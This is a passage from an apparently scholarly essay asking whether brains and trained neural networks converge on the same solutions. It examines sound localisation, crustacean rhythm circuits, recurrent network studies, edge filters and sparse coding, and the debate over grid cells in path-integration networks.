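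The theorems allow for architectural differences such as width and depth, and Yamins and Nayebi extend them to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The matching of individual units applies to the components that compute those results, but not to the residual stream, so researchers who look for matching units there may miss matches elsewhere. The theorems are harder to apply to brains, because neurons send discrete pulses and signals travel backwards as well as forwards. Yamins and Nayebi expect the core ideas to carry over to networks with feedback, but their main theorems are about networks without it.

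They conclude that convergent evolution between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. That is a reasonable conjecture for a vision network and the parts of the brain that recognise objects, since both receive images and can name what is in them. But the theorems give little reason to expect matching units in a language model and a brain until someone identifies a task that both perform and a stage at which they agree.

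### How owls and mammals locate sounds

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and both barn owls and mammals use this difference to locate sounds. Ears that work well in air evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and mammals, so comparing the two groups' circuits for this task is a natural test of whether a shared problem leads to a shared solution.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a nervous system to locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Signals from the ears travel along nerve fibres of different lengths to a row of neurons, each of which responds most when both signals arrive together. If the sound comes from the left, the left ear's signal starts earlier, so the two signals arrive together at a neuron whose fibre from the left ear is long enough to make up the difference. Each neuron stands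 for a direction, and the most active one indicates where the sound is. The barn owl's brainstem contains an arrangement much like this.

Small mammals such as gerbils appear to use a different code. Many of their neurons respond most to time differences longer than the animal's head can produce. These neurons are poor markers of a particular direction, but their activity changes steeply across the range of differences that do occur. Many researchers therefore think that these animals compare the overall activity of two large groups of neurons, one on each side of the brain. How far this applies to other mammals is still disputed.

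If this account is right, owls and gerbils compute much the same function but differ at the algorithmic level. They represent the time difference in different ways, and to read it out, the owl's brain finds the most active neuron while the gerbil's compares two totals. Damage should also affect them differently. Losing a few neighbouring neurons should mainly affect the owl's judgments of one direction, whereas weakening one side of the gerbil's brain should shift its judgments of many directions.

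Nicol Harper and David McAlpine argued in 2004 that both codes may be optimal. They calculated which arrangement of neurons would represent the time differences most accurately, and found that the best arrangement depends on head size and sound frequency. Small heads and low frequencies favour two groups, and large heads and high frequencies favour a spread of neurons like the owl's. Barn owls have small heads, but they use unusually high frequencies. So the owl and the gerbil may not be counterexamples to the contravariance principle, because they don't face quite the same problem.

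But this defence requires anyone who argues that a brain and a network share a problem to describe the problem in enough detail to determine the solution. The description "locating sounds by their arrival times" was too vague to predict the code, and it is already much more specific than "seeing" or "using language".

### Many circuits for one rhythm

A small cluster of neurons produces the rhythms that move the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. One of these rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, consists of three types of neuron firing bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the circuit has to be set up to produce it. They simulated 20,250,000 variants of a simplified circuit with three neurons and seven connections, using five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each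 connection.

About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers used recordings from 99 lobsters to work out the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, were within the normal range on all 15.

The stricter test ruled out almost nine-tenths of the circuits that had passed the looser one, but it didn't make the connection strengths of the remaining circuits much more alike. These circuits included every possible combination of the model neurons, and six of the seven connections still ranged from zero to the maximum strength. The seventh was weak in nearly all the successful circuits, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of circuits whose rhythms differed from a chosen example by less than 10% on every feature, and even within these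 groups, most of the connections varied over the whole range.

These differences are mainly at the implementation level. The successful circuits produce the same output by broadly the same procedure, in which a pacemaker repeatedly silences the other neurons and they fire in turn as they recover. Connection strength would normally count as an implementation detail. But some circuits lacked certain connections altogether, so in a more detailed description, their procedures would differ too.

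*Models Wagging the Dog* (Nowotny and Rabinovich) critically examines whether a database of simulated circuits can show that real circuits vary this much. Some direct evidence that they do vary comes from *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018), which reports that many of the important properties differ between animals by a factor of two to six. Crabs cope well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, but under extreme changes the rhythm breaks down and differences between individuals become visible. Two systems that behave alike in all ordinary conditions can therefore still behave differently in unusual ones.

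A defender of contravariance could reply that producing three bursts in a fixed order is an easy task. Real circuits also have to work while various chemicals alter their neurons and connections, and Prinz and colleagues note that even fewer simulated circuits might qualify if they had to do the same.

### Recurrent networks trained on the same task

Researchers can repeat the experiment with thousands of artificial networks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks, in which activity carries over from one moment to the next. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures and two activation functions (the nonlinear function that each unit applies).

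In one task, the network received three signals and had to remember whether the latest pulse on each had been +1 or −1. There are eight possible combinations, and the typical network had eight stable states, one for each. It also had unstable states that steered its activity towards the right stable state when a new pulse arrived. The researchers mapped the states and the routes between them, and the maps were very similar across architectures. They had to leave out networks with an unusual number of states, less than 10% of the total, so the agreement across all the networks was slightly lower than it appears in the maps.

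The networks' representational geometry varied much more. The researchers measured this by checking how well a linear transformation could line up the activity of two networks, which is close to a test of weak alignment. The results depended systematically on the architecture and the activation function. In another task, the networks had to keep a running total of one noisy signal while ignoring a second. All the architectures used a similar strategy, but the simplest one kept the total in a single pattern of activity, while the more complex ones spread it over many.

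Both findings concern the algorithmic level. The networks went through much the same steps, if we describe the steps coarsely, but used different representations. Whether they had "the same solution" depends on whether "solution" means the steps or the representations.

The running-total task also revealed a problem with measuring similarity by geometry. A trained network could look more like an untrained network with the same activation function than like a trained network with a different one. A high similarity score may therefore reflect how two networks are built more than what they have learned.

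Even the shared steps may result partly from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that could be predicted linearly from the activity of earlier ones. The later networks still learned tasks of this kind, but they kept information in constantly changing patterns of activity rather than in stable states. Some did better than ordinary networks on difficult, unfamiliar versions of the tasks. The tasks therefore allow other solutions, which ordinary training tends not to find. Brains may not share that tendency if they learn by a different method.

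Ordinary training doesn't always lead networks to the same solution either. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks that learned to switch between rhythms.

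### What makes convergence more or less likely

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the contravariance principle most directly, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including path integration (keeping track of position by adding up movements). They then measured how much the networks differed in their dynamics (how activity changes over time), their weights, and their performance on trials or delays longer than those in training.

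| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Performance on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training that reshapes internal features more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours fewer or simpler connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

As predicted, harder tasks made the dynamics more alike, whether the researchers added more signals, required a longer memory or asked for a second answer. But harder tasks also made the weights less alike, and Huang and colleagues add that representational geometry did not follow the same pattern as dynamics. Evidence that hard tasks produce similar dynamics therefore does not show that they produce similar representations.

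Yamins and Nayebi think their theory predicts these results, because different weights can carry out the same computation if the units are in a different order, have different scales or include some redundant ones. However, Huang and colleagues' measure already allows for differences in the order of the units. If redundant units explain much of the remaining difference, the networks were not minimal, and the zippering theorem doesn't apply to them.

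Whether a shared problem leads to a shared solution depends on the inputs as well as the problem's difficulty. Owls and gerbils receive the same kind of signal, but differences in head size and sound frequency may be enough to favour different codes. Edge filters are a more promising case for convergence, since eyes and cameras both take in images of a world full of edges. A language model that learns only from text has much less in common with a child, who learns words while seeing, touching and wanting things.

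The effect of resource limits is less straightforward. Cao and Yamins suggest that networks only just large enough for a task will be the most tightly constrained, but Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike when they held constant how much training reshaped the networks' features. They note that in standard networks, greater size can have the opposite effect. Penalties on connections, which are closer to the limits on a brain's wiring, did make networks more alike, but every network compared faced the same penalty. Brains and language models operate under different limits, which could just as well make them less alike.

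Huang and colleagues also used one basic architecture and one training method throughout. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied the architecture and activation function, the geometry changed even though the task stayed the same. A brain and a language model differ in architecture, learning method, inputs and resource limits. A shared task would therefore have to be very constraining to produce the same algorithm in both.

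## What do edge filters in vision networks show?

In the late 1950s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing them spots and bars of light on a screen. Each neuron responded only to light in a small part of the cat's view, called the neuron's receptive field. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, many neurons responded strongly to a bar or edge at one angle and hardly at all when the experimenters turned it far enough. Hubel and Wiesel called the simplest of these neurons simple cells. A simple cell's receptive field is divided into parallel strips. Light in some strips excites the cell, and light in others inhibits it. Complex cells also respond best to an edge at a particular angle, but the edge can fall anywhere in the receptive field.

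Neuroscientists usually approximate a simple cell's receptive field with a Gabor function, a pattern of stripes that fades out away from its centre. Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, uses a version equivalent to this one, where *x* runs along the stripes and *y* across them:

*G*(*x*, *y*) = *A* exp[−½(*x*²/*s*² + *y*²/*t*²)] cos(*ky* + *p*)

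The exponential is a bell-shaped bump that confines the pattern to one area, and *s* and *t* set its length and width. The cosine makes the stripes, *k* sets how close together they are, and *p* shifts them sideways. If *p* is 0, a stripe runs through the centre and the cell responds best to a bar. If *p* is 90°, a boundary between light and dark runs through the centre and the cell responds best to an edge. *A* sets the overall strength. With two numbers for the pattern's position and one for its angle, the formula has eight adjustable numbers.

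### Edge filters in artificial networks

AlexNet, a network that researchers at the University of Toronto trained in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, developed similar filters in its first layer. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes them as blobs and oriented edges and bars of various sizes. According to *Convergent Learning* (2015), first layers trained on natural images tend to learn Gabor-like filters and blobs of colour. The networks it compared still differed in which filters were most active. In one network the most active filters were black and blue, a pattern the others did not show.

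In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) trained a network on small greyscale photographs and fitted Gabor functions to its 64 first-layer filters to measure how closely they matched. For the 48 filters that matched best, the mean correlation between filter and fit was about 0.93, so the Gabor shape accounted for roughly 86% of the variation in the weights. Some of the remaining filters had more complicated shapes.

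The researchers had also added a stage before the first layer to imitate the relay between the eye and the cortex. This stage was a single filter, learned along with the rest of the network. Without it, the first layer contained a mixture of Gabor-like filters and round blobs. The figure of 0.93 therefore describes the best three-quarters of the filters in a network designed to resemble the visual system. A Gabor function has eight adjustable numbers and will match part of any grid of 49 weights, so it would help to know how well Gabor functions fit random filters of the same size.

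Some of the likeness comes from copying. Engineers modelled convolutional networks on the visual cortex and connected each first-layer unit to only a small patch of the image, which makes the filters local. But the filters' preference for particular angles came from training, so that part of the likeness may be convergence.

### Sparse coding

The best-known explanation of these filters doesn't involve recognising anything. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for a set of features that could describe natural images economically, with only a few features active at a time. They took patches 16 pixels square from ten photographs of the American northwest. Their program described each patch as a weighted sum of 192 features, each of which was itself a small image and started out random. The program had to make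 this cost as low as possible:

*E* = Σ<sub>x,y</sub> [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *y*)]² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> *S*(*a*<sub>i</sub>/σ)

*I* is the patch, *f*<sub>i</sub> is a feature, and *a*<sub>i</sub> is its activity, or how much of that feature goes into the sum. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over all pixels. The second is a penalty on activity. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and σ sets the scale for activity within it.

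The penalty function *S* has to give a lower total penalty when activity is concentrated in a few features than when it is spread out. One function that does this is *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²). If σ is 1, two features with an activity of 1 each have a total penalty of 2 log 2, about 1.39. A single feature with an activity of √2, which has the same total squared activity, has a penalty of log 3, about 1.10.

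For each patch, the program kept the features fixed and found the activities that minimised the cost. After every 100 patches, it changed each feature slightly in the direction that would have lowered the average cost. It also rescaled the features, because otherwise making them very strong and the activities tiny would have avoided the penalty. After about 4,000 updates the features stopped changing. Nearly all were local and oriented, and each responded to detail of a particular size, like a simple cell. They were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the receptive fields of real simple cells.

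Olshausen and Field also tried the method on synthetic images. They made some from scattered single pixels, some from gratings (regular stripes that cover the whole patch), and some from Gabor functions. In each case, the program learned the pieces they had used. The method finds whatever pieces the images are made of, so it yields edge filters only when the images contain edges.

Some kinds of economy don't produce edge filters. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds features with uncorrelated activities that capture as much of the variation in the images as possible. On natural images, these features stretch across the whole patch and mostly look nothing like receptive fields. PCA uses only how pairs of pixels vary together, but an edge is a relationship among many pixels. Olshausen and Field point out that PCA's features look the same even when the waves that make up the images are shifted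 at random, which destroys the edges.

### The same filters from other objectives

Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for features whose activities are as statistically independent as possible, also learns oriented filters from natural images. But this is not a fully separate confirmation, because Loxley shows that ICA's learning rule follows from that of sparse coding when there is no noise and no more features than are needed to represent the images.

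*Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* uses a different kind of model, which learns to assign high probabilities to image patches like those in its training data. The model learned filters fairly similar to those from ICA after training on 40,000 greyscale patches. *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons* also changes the learning mechanism. Its simulated neuron, which sends discrete pulses, developed an oriented filter through a combination of biologically inspired learning rules.

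The match with real cells is still imperfect. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* mentions that the neuroscientist Dario Ringach found important differences between the features ICA learns and the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques. It is also unclear how much an oriented code reduces redundancy. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) reports that some earlier studies found hardly any redundancy left for ICA to remove after PCA, while others put the extra gain at more than 100%.

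Object classification differs most from the other objectives, because nothing in it rewards an economical description of the image. Classifiers might develop edge filters because edges help them recognise objects, and Chowers and Weiss (2022) tested a version of this idea in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*. They measured how strongly a network's first layer as a whole responds to coarse, medium and fine detail, and called the result its energy profile. Trained networks responded most to medium detail, while untrained networks responded about equally to all levels. The profiles of trained networks correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 when the networks started from different random weights, and at 0.80 to 0.92 between two different architectures.

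Chowers and Weiss then froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. Deep networks did almost as well as before, apparently because the later layers compensated. They also trained networks on images with random labels, which a network could only memorise. The energy profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those of networks trained on the true labels. These results count against the contravariance principle as an explanation of these first layers, since the task doesn't require them.

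The researchers themselves attribute the profile to the images and the training method. For a simplified network, they proved that if the labels are unrelated to simple patterns in the images, the first layer's response to each pattern depends only on how strong that pattern is in the images and on how long and how fast the network trains. With enough training, the response becomes inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. Their formula for this response also fitted real networks well, with correlations of 0.90 or more. When they sorted images into classes by the strength of one pattern, making the labels depend on it, the networks trained on true and random labels no longer had similar profiles.

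However, an energy profile describes the whole set of filters, not the shape of each one, so two first layers could have the same profile but no filters in common. The theory also relies on the same pairwise statistics as PCA, which are not enough to produce local, oriented features. Chowers and Weiss have explained why first layers favour the same levels of detail, but this only partly explains edge filters.

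Training on photographs doesn't guarantee edge filters either. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) used four learning rules to train networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. All the networks had first-layer filters that looked like patches of contrasting colours. On a measure of how Gabor-like the filters were, standard training scored 1.99 and random weights 1.73, with a spread of about 0.5 among the filters in each case. The untrained network also resembled human V1 activity slightly more than the trained one. Bertoni and colleagues did get Gabor-like filters from the same photographs, but they had removed the colour and used a different architecture. Training on images seems to produce edge filters often, but the result depends on the details of the setup.

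### Two theories of what the filters are for

Marr had his own theory of these cells, set out in *Theory of Edge Detection* (Marr and Hildreth, 1980). Marr and Hildreth start from the purpose of early vision, which they take to be describing the image so that later stages can work out the shape, distance, colouring and lighting of surfaces. Changes in brightness matter for this because they occur where one surface ends, turns or falls into shadow.

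In Marr and Hildreth's theory, the visual system first blurs the image by several amounts, since changes in brightness can be sharp or gradual. It then looks for where each change is steepest. Suppose the brightness along a row of pixels is 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. The steps between neighbours are 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, and the changes in those steps are 10, 10, −10, −10. The sign flips between the pixels with values 20 and 40, where the brightness rises fastest. Marr and Hildreth call this a zero-crossing. They proposed that cells in the relay between eye and cortex compute something close to these second differences, using round receptive fields that have no preferred angle. Some simple cells would then combine signals from both sides of a row of zero-crossings and respond only if both sides are active, signalling an edge to later stages.

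There is some evidence for both parts. The extra filter that Bertoni and colleagues' network learned correlated at about 0.94 with the round shape Marr and Hildreth derived for the relay cells. *Zero-crossing detectors in primary visual cortex?* reports cortical receptive fields whose layout resembles what the theory requires.

The same cells have different functions in the two theories. For Marr and Hildreth, a simple cell's activity means that there is an edge at a certain place. In sparse coding, it is one of the numbers needed to rebuild the image, and no step has to determine whether an edge is present. In both theories, though, edge filters suit a world of contours, creases, scratches and shadows rather than ripples. Marr and Hildreth justify their method by observing that the visible world is like this, and sparse coding produces gratings instead of edge filters when the images consist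 of ripples.

This makes it risky to infer a purpose from tuning. The same tuning suits both a system that locates the edges of surfaces and one that describes images efficiently. Chowers and Weiss add that some of what first layers have in common may be a by-product of training that serves no purpose in the task.

The theories also involve different steps. In Marr and Hildreth's theory, cells need to combine signals roughly as a logical "and" does. In sparse coding, features compete to account for the same part of the image, which makes each one more selective than its weights alone would suggest. A first-layer filter in an ordinary convolutional network does neither when it computes its weighted sum. By Marr and Hildreth's standard, it isn't an edge detector. They argued that a cell that only adds up its inputs can respond more to a bright edge than to a dim bar, even if its receptive field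 is shaped like a bar, so its activity doesn't establish which of the two is there.

### Features that researchers found in networks first

Neuroscientists had known about simple cells for about fifty years when AlexNet appeared, so researchers who examined its filters knew what to look for. A feature that researchers find in artificial networks first and in animals later is stronger evidence of convergence, because nobody could have chosen the network or described its features to fit the animal.

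High-low frequency detectors come close to this. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to a boundary with fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. A typical example is the boundary between a hummingbird's sharp feathers and a blurred background. The units were unexpected, but the paper reports similar ones in three other networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

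*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues recorded neurons in V1 while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and trained networks to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used these networks to create 20 pictures that differed as much as possible but were all predicted to excite it strongly. They then showed the pictures to the same mice. On average, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best picture, not far below the predicted 85%.

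In many of these neurons, the receptive field had two parts, one that responded to a fixed pattern and one that responded to any piece of a certain texture. In about 77% of the neurons tested, the texture part preferred finer detail. The researchers also simulated the neurons' responses to pictures of birds in which stripes replaced both bird and background. For 99.1% of neurons, the picture that excited the neuron most included a boundary. The two sides of the boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were for 39.2% of neurons, and in both fineness and angle for another 38.3%.

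These last figures are predictions from a model of the neurons, not recordings. Ding and colleagues were studying which changes to a picture V1 neurons tolerate, not looking for high-low frequency detectors, and noted the parallel when they discussed their results. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers listed a network's unexpected features in advance, said where in the brain to look for them, and reported the failures too.

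Theories of image statistics can also make predictions of this kind. *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer, 2005) applied ICA to the simulated outputs of complex cells and predicted that some cells in V2, the next visual area, respond to an edge at several levels of detail at once.

### What the shared filters support

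Many vision networks and many mammals represent images with similar features in the early stages of processing. This is evidence of a similarity at the algorithmic level, though more in representations than in steps. The similarity probably arises from the statistics of natural images, together with either a pressure towards efficient representation or a training method that has a similar effect.

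Under the transfer condition, this gives some reason to expect a network to share human traits that come from those features. For example, people see medium detail more easily than very coarse or very fine detail, and the first layers that Chowers and Weiss studied are also more sensitive to medium detail. But the network as a whole may not be, because later layers can compensate for the first.

The filters are weak evidence of what later layers do or what the system is for. Chowers and Weiss found much the same energy profile whether networks sorted everyday objects, classified faces or memorised random labels. Anyone who saw only the first layer would have trouble telling which of these tasks a network performed, let alone whether it had a humanlike bias or motive.

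People who draw stronger conclusions from these findings can reply that the similarity continues beyond the first layer. High-low frequency detectors, an obscure feature, appear at similar depths in several architectures. Where researchers traced the connections, the detectors combined the same two kinds of units, one responding to fine detail and the other to coarse detail. In InceptionV1, the detectors feed into units that detect the boundaries of objects. These networks therefore share a procedure as well as a representation, and the mouse results suggest that brains may have something like it.

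This is a good reply for early vision, but there is much less evidence about procedures in the brain. Ding and colleagues used a map of the connections between mouse neurons to compare 706 connected pairs with nearby unconnected pairs. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the sending one, by 0.16 on their scale, compared with 0.14 for the unconnected pairs. This fits the idea that the cortex builds more tolerant features out of less tolerant ones, but it doesn't show that mice combine fine and coarse detail in the way InceptionV1 does. The mice also hadn't learned to sort photographs into categories, so if they share this feature with an image classifier, the images are a more likely explanation than a shared purpose.

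## What do grid cells in navigation networks show?

Edge filters seem to depend more on a network's training images than on its task. Grid cells look like a better example of a shared problem leading to a shared solution. Researchers have found grid-like units in networks trained for path integration (adding up movements to keep track of position), and many neuroscientists think grid cells do path integration in animals. Path integration lets someone who walks three metres east and then four metres north in the dark work out that the starting point is five metres away.

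### Grid cells, place cells and modules

In 2005, Torkel Hafting, Marianne Fyhn and colleagues reported grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex of rats. Each cell fired at positions that formed a lattice, which stayed the same whatever the animal's speed or direction. The medial entorhinal cortex sends signals to the hippocampus, where John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky had found place cells in 1971. A place cell usually fires at one location in a small enclosure but may fire at several in a large one.

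Moser and colleagues (2014) explain that when an animal enters a new environment, the set of active place cells changes unpredictably, while the firing patterns of grid cells keep the same positions relative to one another. This suggests that grid cells help to measure space in general rather than mark particular places. Researchers have since reported similar cells in mice, bats, monkeys and humans. In monkeys, their firing depends on where the animal is looking, and some of the human evidence comes from brain scans, which can't pick out single cells.

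Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but the lattices are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the whole space. A rat has only a few modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

Modules let a small number of cells represent many positions. In a one-dimensional example, an animal in a corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, might have two modules. The first has three cells, numbered 0 to 2, and each fires at every third position. The second has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and each fires at every fourth. The active cell's number is the remainder when the position is divided by 3 in the first module and by 4 in the second. At position 7, the active pair is (1, 3). Every position has its own pair, so seven cells can do what would take 12 place cells. Adding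 a third module with five cells would let 12 cells represent 60 positions.

A step to the right always moves each module to its next cell, or from its last cell back to cell 0, so a step from position 7 to position 8 changes the pair from (1, 3) to (2, 0). Each module updates independently of the other. If each cell instead fired at a few randomly scattered positions, the combination of active cells could still identify the animal's position, but the animal would have to learn the effect of a step separately for each combination.

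This code is harder to read than a place-cell code. A neuron can't respond only at position 7 by taking a weighted sum of the seven cells. Positions 3 and 4 together activate the same cells as positions 0 and 7, so any weighted sum that is zero at 0, 3 and 4 is also zero at 7. The neuron needs a nonlinear step, such as firing only when both of the cells for position 7 are active.

The cells in a module also leave the same positions ambiguous. The first module is in the same state at positions 1, 4, 7 and 10, so its activity can't distinguish between them. If the network only had to record positions, scattering the fields would usually make better use of the same number of cells. Shifted copies of one lattice make most sense in a system that has to update its position from movement.

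In the corridor, each module's states form a ring. On a floor, a module's activity repeats in two directions, so its states form the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues found this shape in the activity of real grid cells (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022).

### Do animals use grid cells for path integration?

Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration, but it also destroys many kinds of cell besides grid cells. In 2018, Gil and colleagues used a more selective method in mice, removing one type of receptor from neurons in and around this region. This disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells largely intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

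Dorrell and Whittington's 2026 review of theories of grid cells, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, originally called this kind of evidence specific and strong. Peer reviewers objected that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that Gil and colleagues' results have other interpretations. One added that it is still unclear whether grid cells perform path integration or merely reflect its result. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their wording, though they still think the evidence as a whole points to path integration.

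*Topological decoding of grid cell activity* (2025) reconstructs short stretches of an animal's path from recordings of a single grid cell module, without outside information about position. The reconstructed path can be a stretched or slanted version of the real one. This shows that a module carries enough information to reconstruct such a path, but it doesn't prove that the animal's brain does so.

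### The first grid-like units in networks

In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks on simulated walks. At each moment, the network received the walker's velocity and had to output the walker's coordinates. Some units developed firing patterns that formed lattices and others formed stripes, but many of the lattices were square.

A DeepMind team led by Andrea Banino published a larger model the same year. The team trained it to output the activity that simulated place cells would have at the walker's position. They applied dropout to one layer, which switched off a random selection of its units at each training step. That layer developed patterns that looked hexagonal. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of grid cells, found it striking that the model "ended up with the grid pattern we know from biology", according to The Scientist's *Artificial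 Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. The network also stopped working outside the arena where it had been trained. When the researchers removed a wall and the simulated animal walked past the wall's former position, the activity of most units stopped changing.

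Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons from a simpler recurrent network. They had presented the core of their theory in 2019, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. The input was again velocity and the target was again a set of simulated place cells, but they made two important choices. They didn't allow units to have negative activity, since a neuron's firing rate can't be negative, and they gave each simulated place cell a central bump with a ring of negative values around it. A penalty on large weights helped the network keep track of position beyond the walls of its training arena.

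Their theory treats each unit's activity map as a sum of waves that run across the floor in different directions. The width of the target's bump and ring determines which wavelength is most useful for reproducing it. Many combinations of waves with that wavelength would do equally well if activity could be negative, but the requirement that it can't be favours one of them. Two waves of height 1 that cross at right angles make a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Three waves at 60° make a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3. The hexagonal pattern has tall peaks and shallow troughs, so less of it is lost when activity can't go below zero.

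Sorscher and colleagues tested this on three kinds of network: their own, one like Banino's, and a single-layer network that received place-cell activity as input. All three developed square lattices when the targets were broad bumps. Adding the negative ring to the targets made the patterns irregular, and banning negative activity as well made them hexagonal. The single-layer network received no information about movement and did no path integration, so its hexagons came from the targets and the ban on negative activity.

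### What 11,000 networks learned

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often training for path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to follow simulated walks in an arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, activation function, training method, random starting weights and how the network had to report its position. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which made grids more likely to appear.

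A network counted as successful at path integration if its error was below 10 centimetres. The criterion for grid cells was lenient, since a network counted as possibly having them if even one unit scored above a threshold on a standard grid score. Most of the networks learned path integration, but few had any unit above the threshold.

The result depended mainly on the format of the output. Networks that had to report coordinates, or a distance and an angle, did not develop grids. Neither did networks whose targets were simple bumps. Lattices appeared with targets known as a difference of softmaxes, or with very similar ones. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the walker's distance from the centre of simulated place cell *i*, the target for that cell is:

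*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(−*d*<sub>i</sub>²/2σ²) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−*d*<sub>j</sub>²/2σ²) − exp(−*d*<sub>i</sub>²/2τ²) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−*d*<sub>j</sub>²/2τ²)

The first term is a narrow bump of width σ, and the second is a broad bump of width τ. Dividing by the sums makes each term add up to 1 across all the cells. If τ is twice σ, the broad bump covers about four times the area, so it is about a quarter as tall. Subtracting it leaves a central peak with a negative ring around it.

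Earlier papers, including Sorscher and colleagues' 2019 paper, had described a version without this division, in which both bumps have a height of 1 and cancel at the centre, leaving no central peak. The papers' code did include the division. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the version described in the papers, they got no grids. They also varied the bumps' relative heights within the range where theory predicts grids. In one dense search of 1,086 runs, only one did better than the difference of softmaxes, and two others with the same settings but different random starting weights did poorly.

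The researchers chose the width σ, which also determined the spacing of the lattice, so the spacing was not a prediction about brains. Almost every network developed only one module. Real place cells vary in width, and many fire at several locations. When the targets varied in the same way, the networks integrated paths just as accurately, but the grids disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues draw two lessons from this. Different objectives can have the same solution, so a match with the brain doesn't reveal what the brain is optimising. One objective can also have many solutions, so training a network on the right task needn't produce the brain's solution. They think it very unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from such networks without already knowing about them. By contrast, Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed in 1997, before the discovery of grid cells, that the brain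 might represent space with a repeating code. Their hand-designed model had lattices, though they were square.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied within months in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argue that the new results agree with their theory, because hexagonal grids emerge reliably when the theory predicts them and not otherwise.

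Schaeffer and colleagues answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), which also summarizes the reply's main points. The reply took the criticism to be that earlier work relied on undisclosed fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues say that all neural networks need some tuning, and that they were objecting to researchers choosing targets that led to grids and then presenting the grids as a natural result of path integration. They argue that the theory concerns the targets and has little to do with path integration, because a simple network can develop grids from such targets without receiving any velocity signal.

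The two groups also disagreed about how sensitive the grids are to target width. According to the rejoinder, the reply showed that grids survived changes in width, but only between 11 and 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and seen grids disappear. They repeated the test with networks of 4,096 units, the size Sorscher and colleagues used, and got the same result.

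The reply also included new code that produced lattices from simple bumps, although the lattices were square. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices depended on a high dropout rate, a high learning rate and a particular training method. Changing any of these removed the lattices without making path integration worse. They also found that banning negative activity increased both hexagonal and square patterns, whereas the theory predicts that it favours hexagons.

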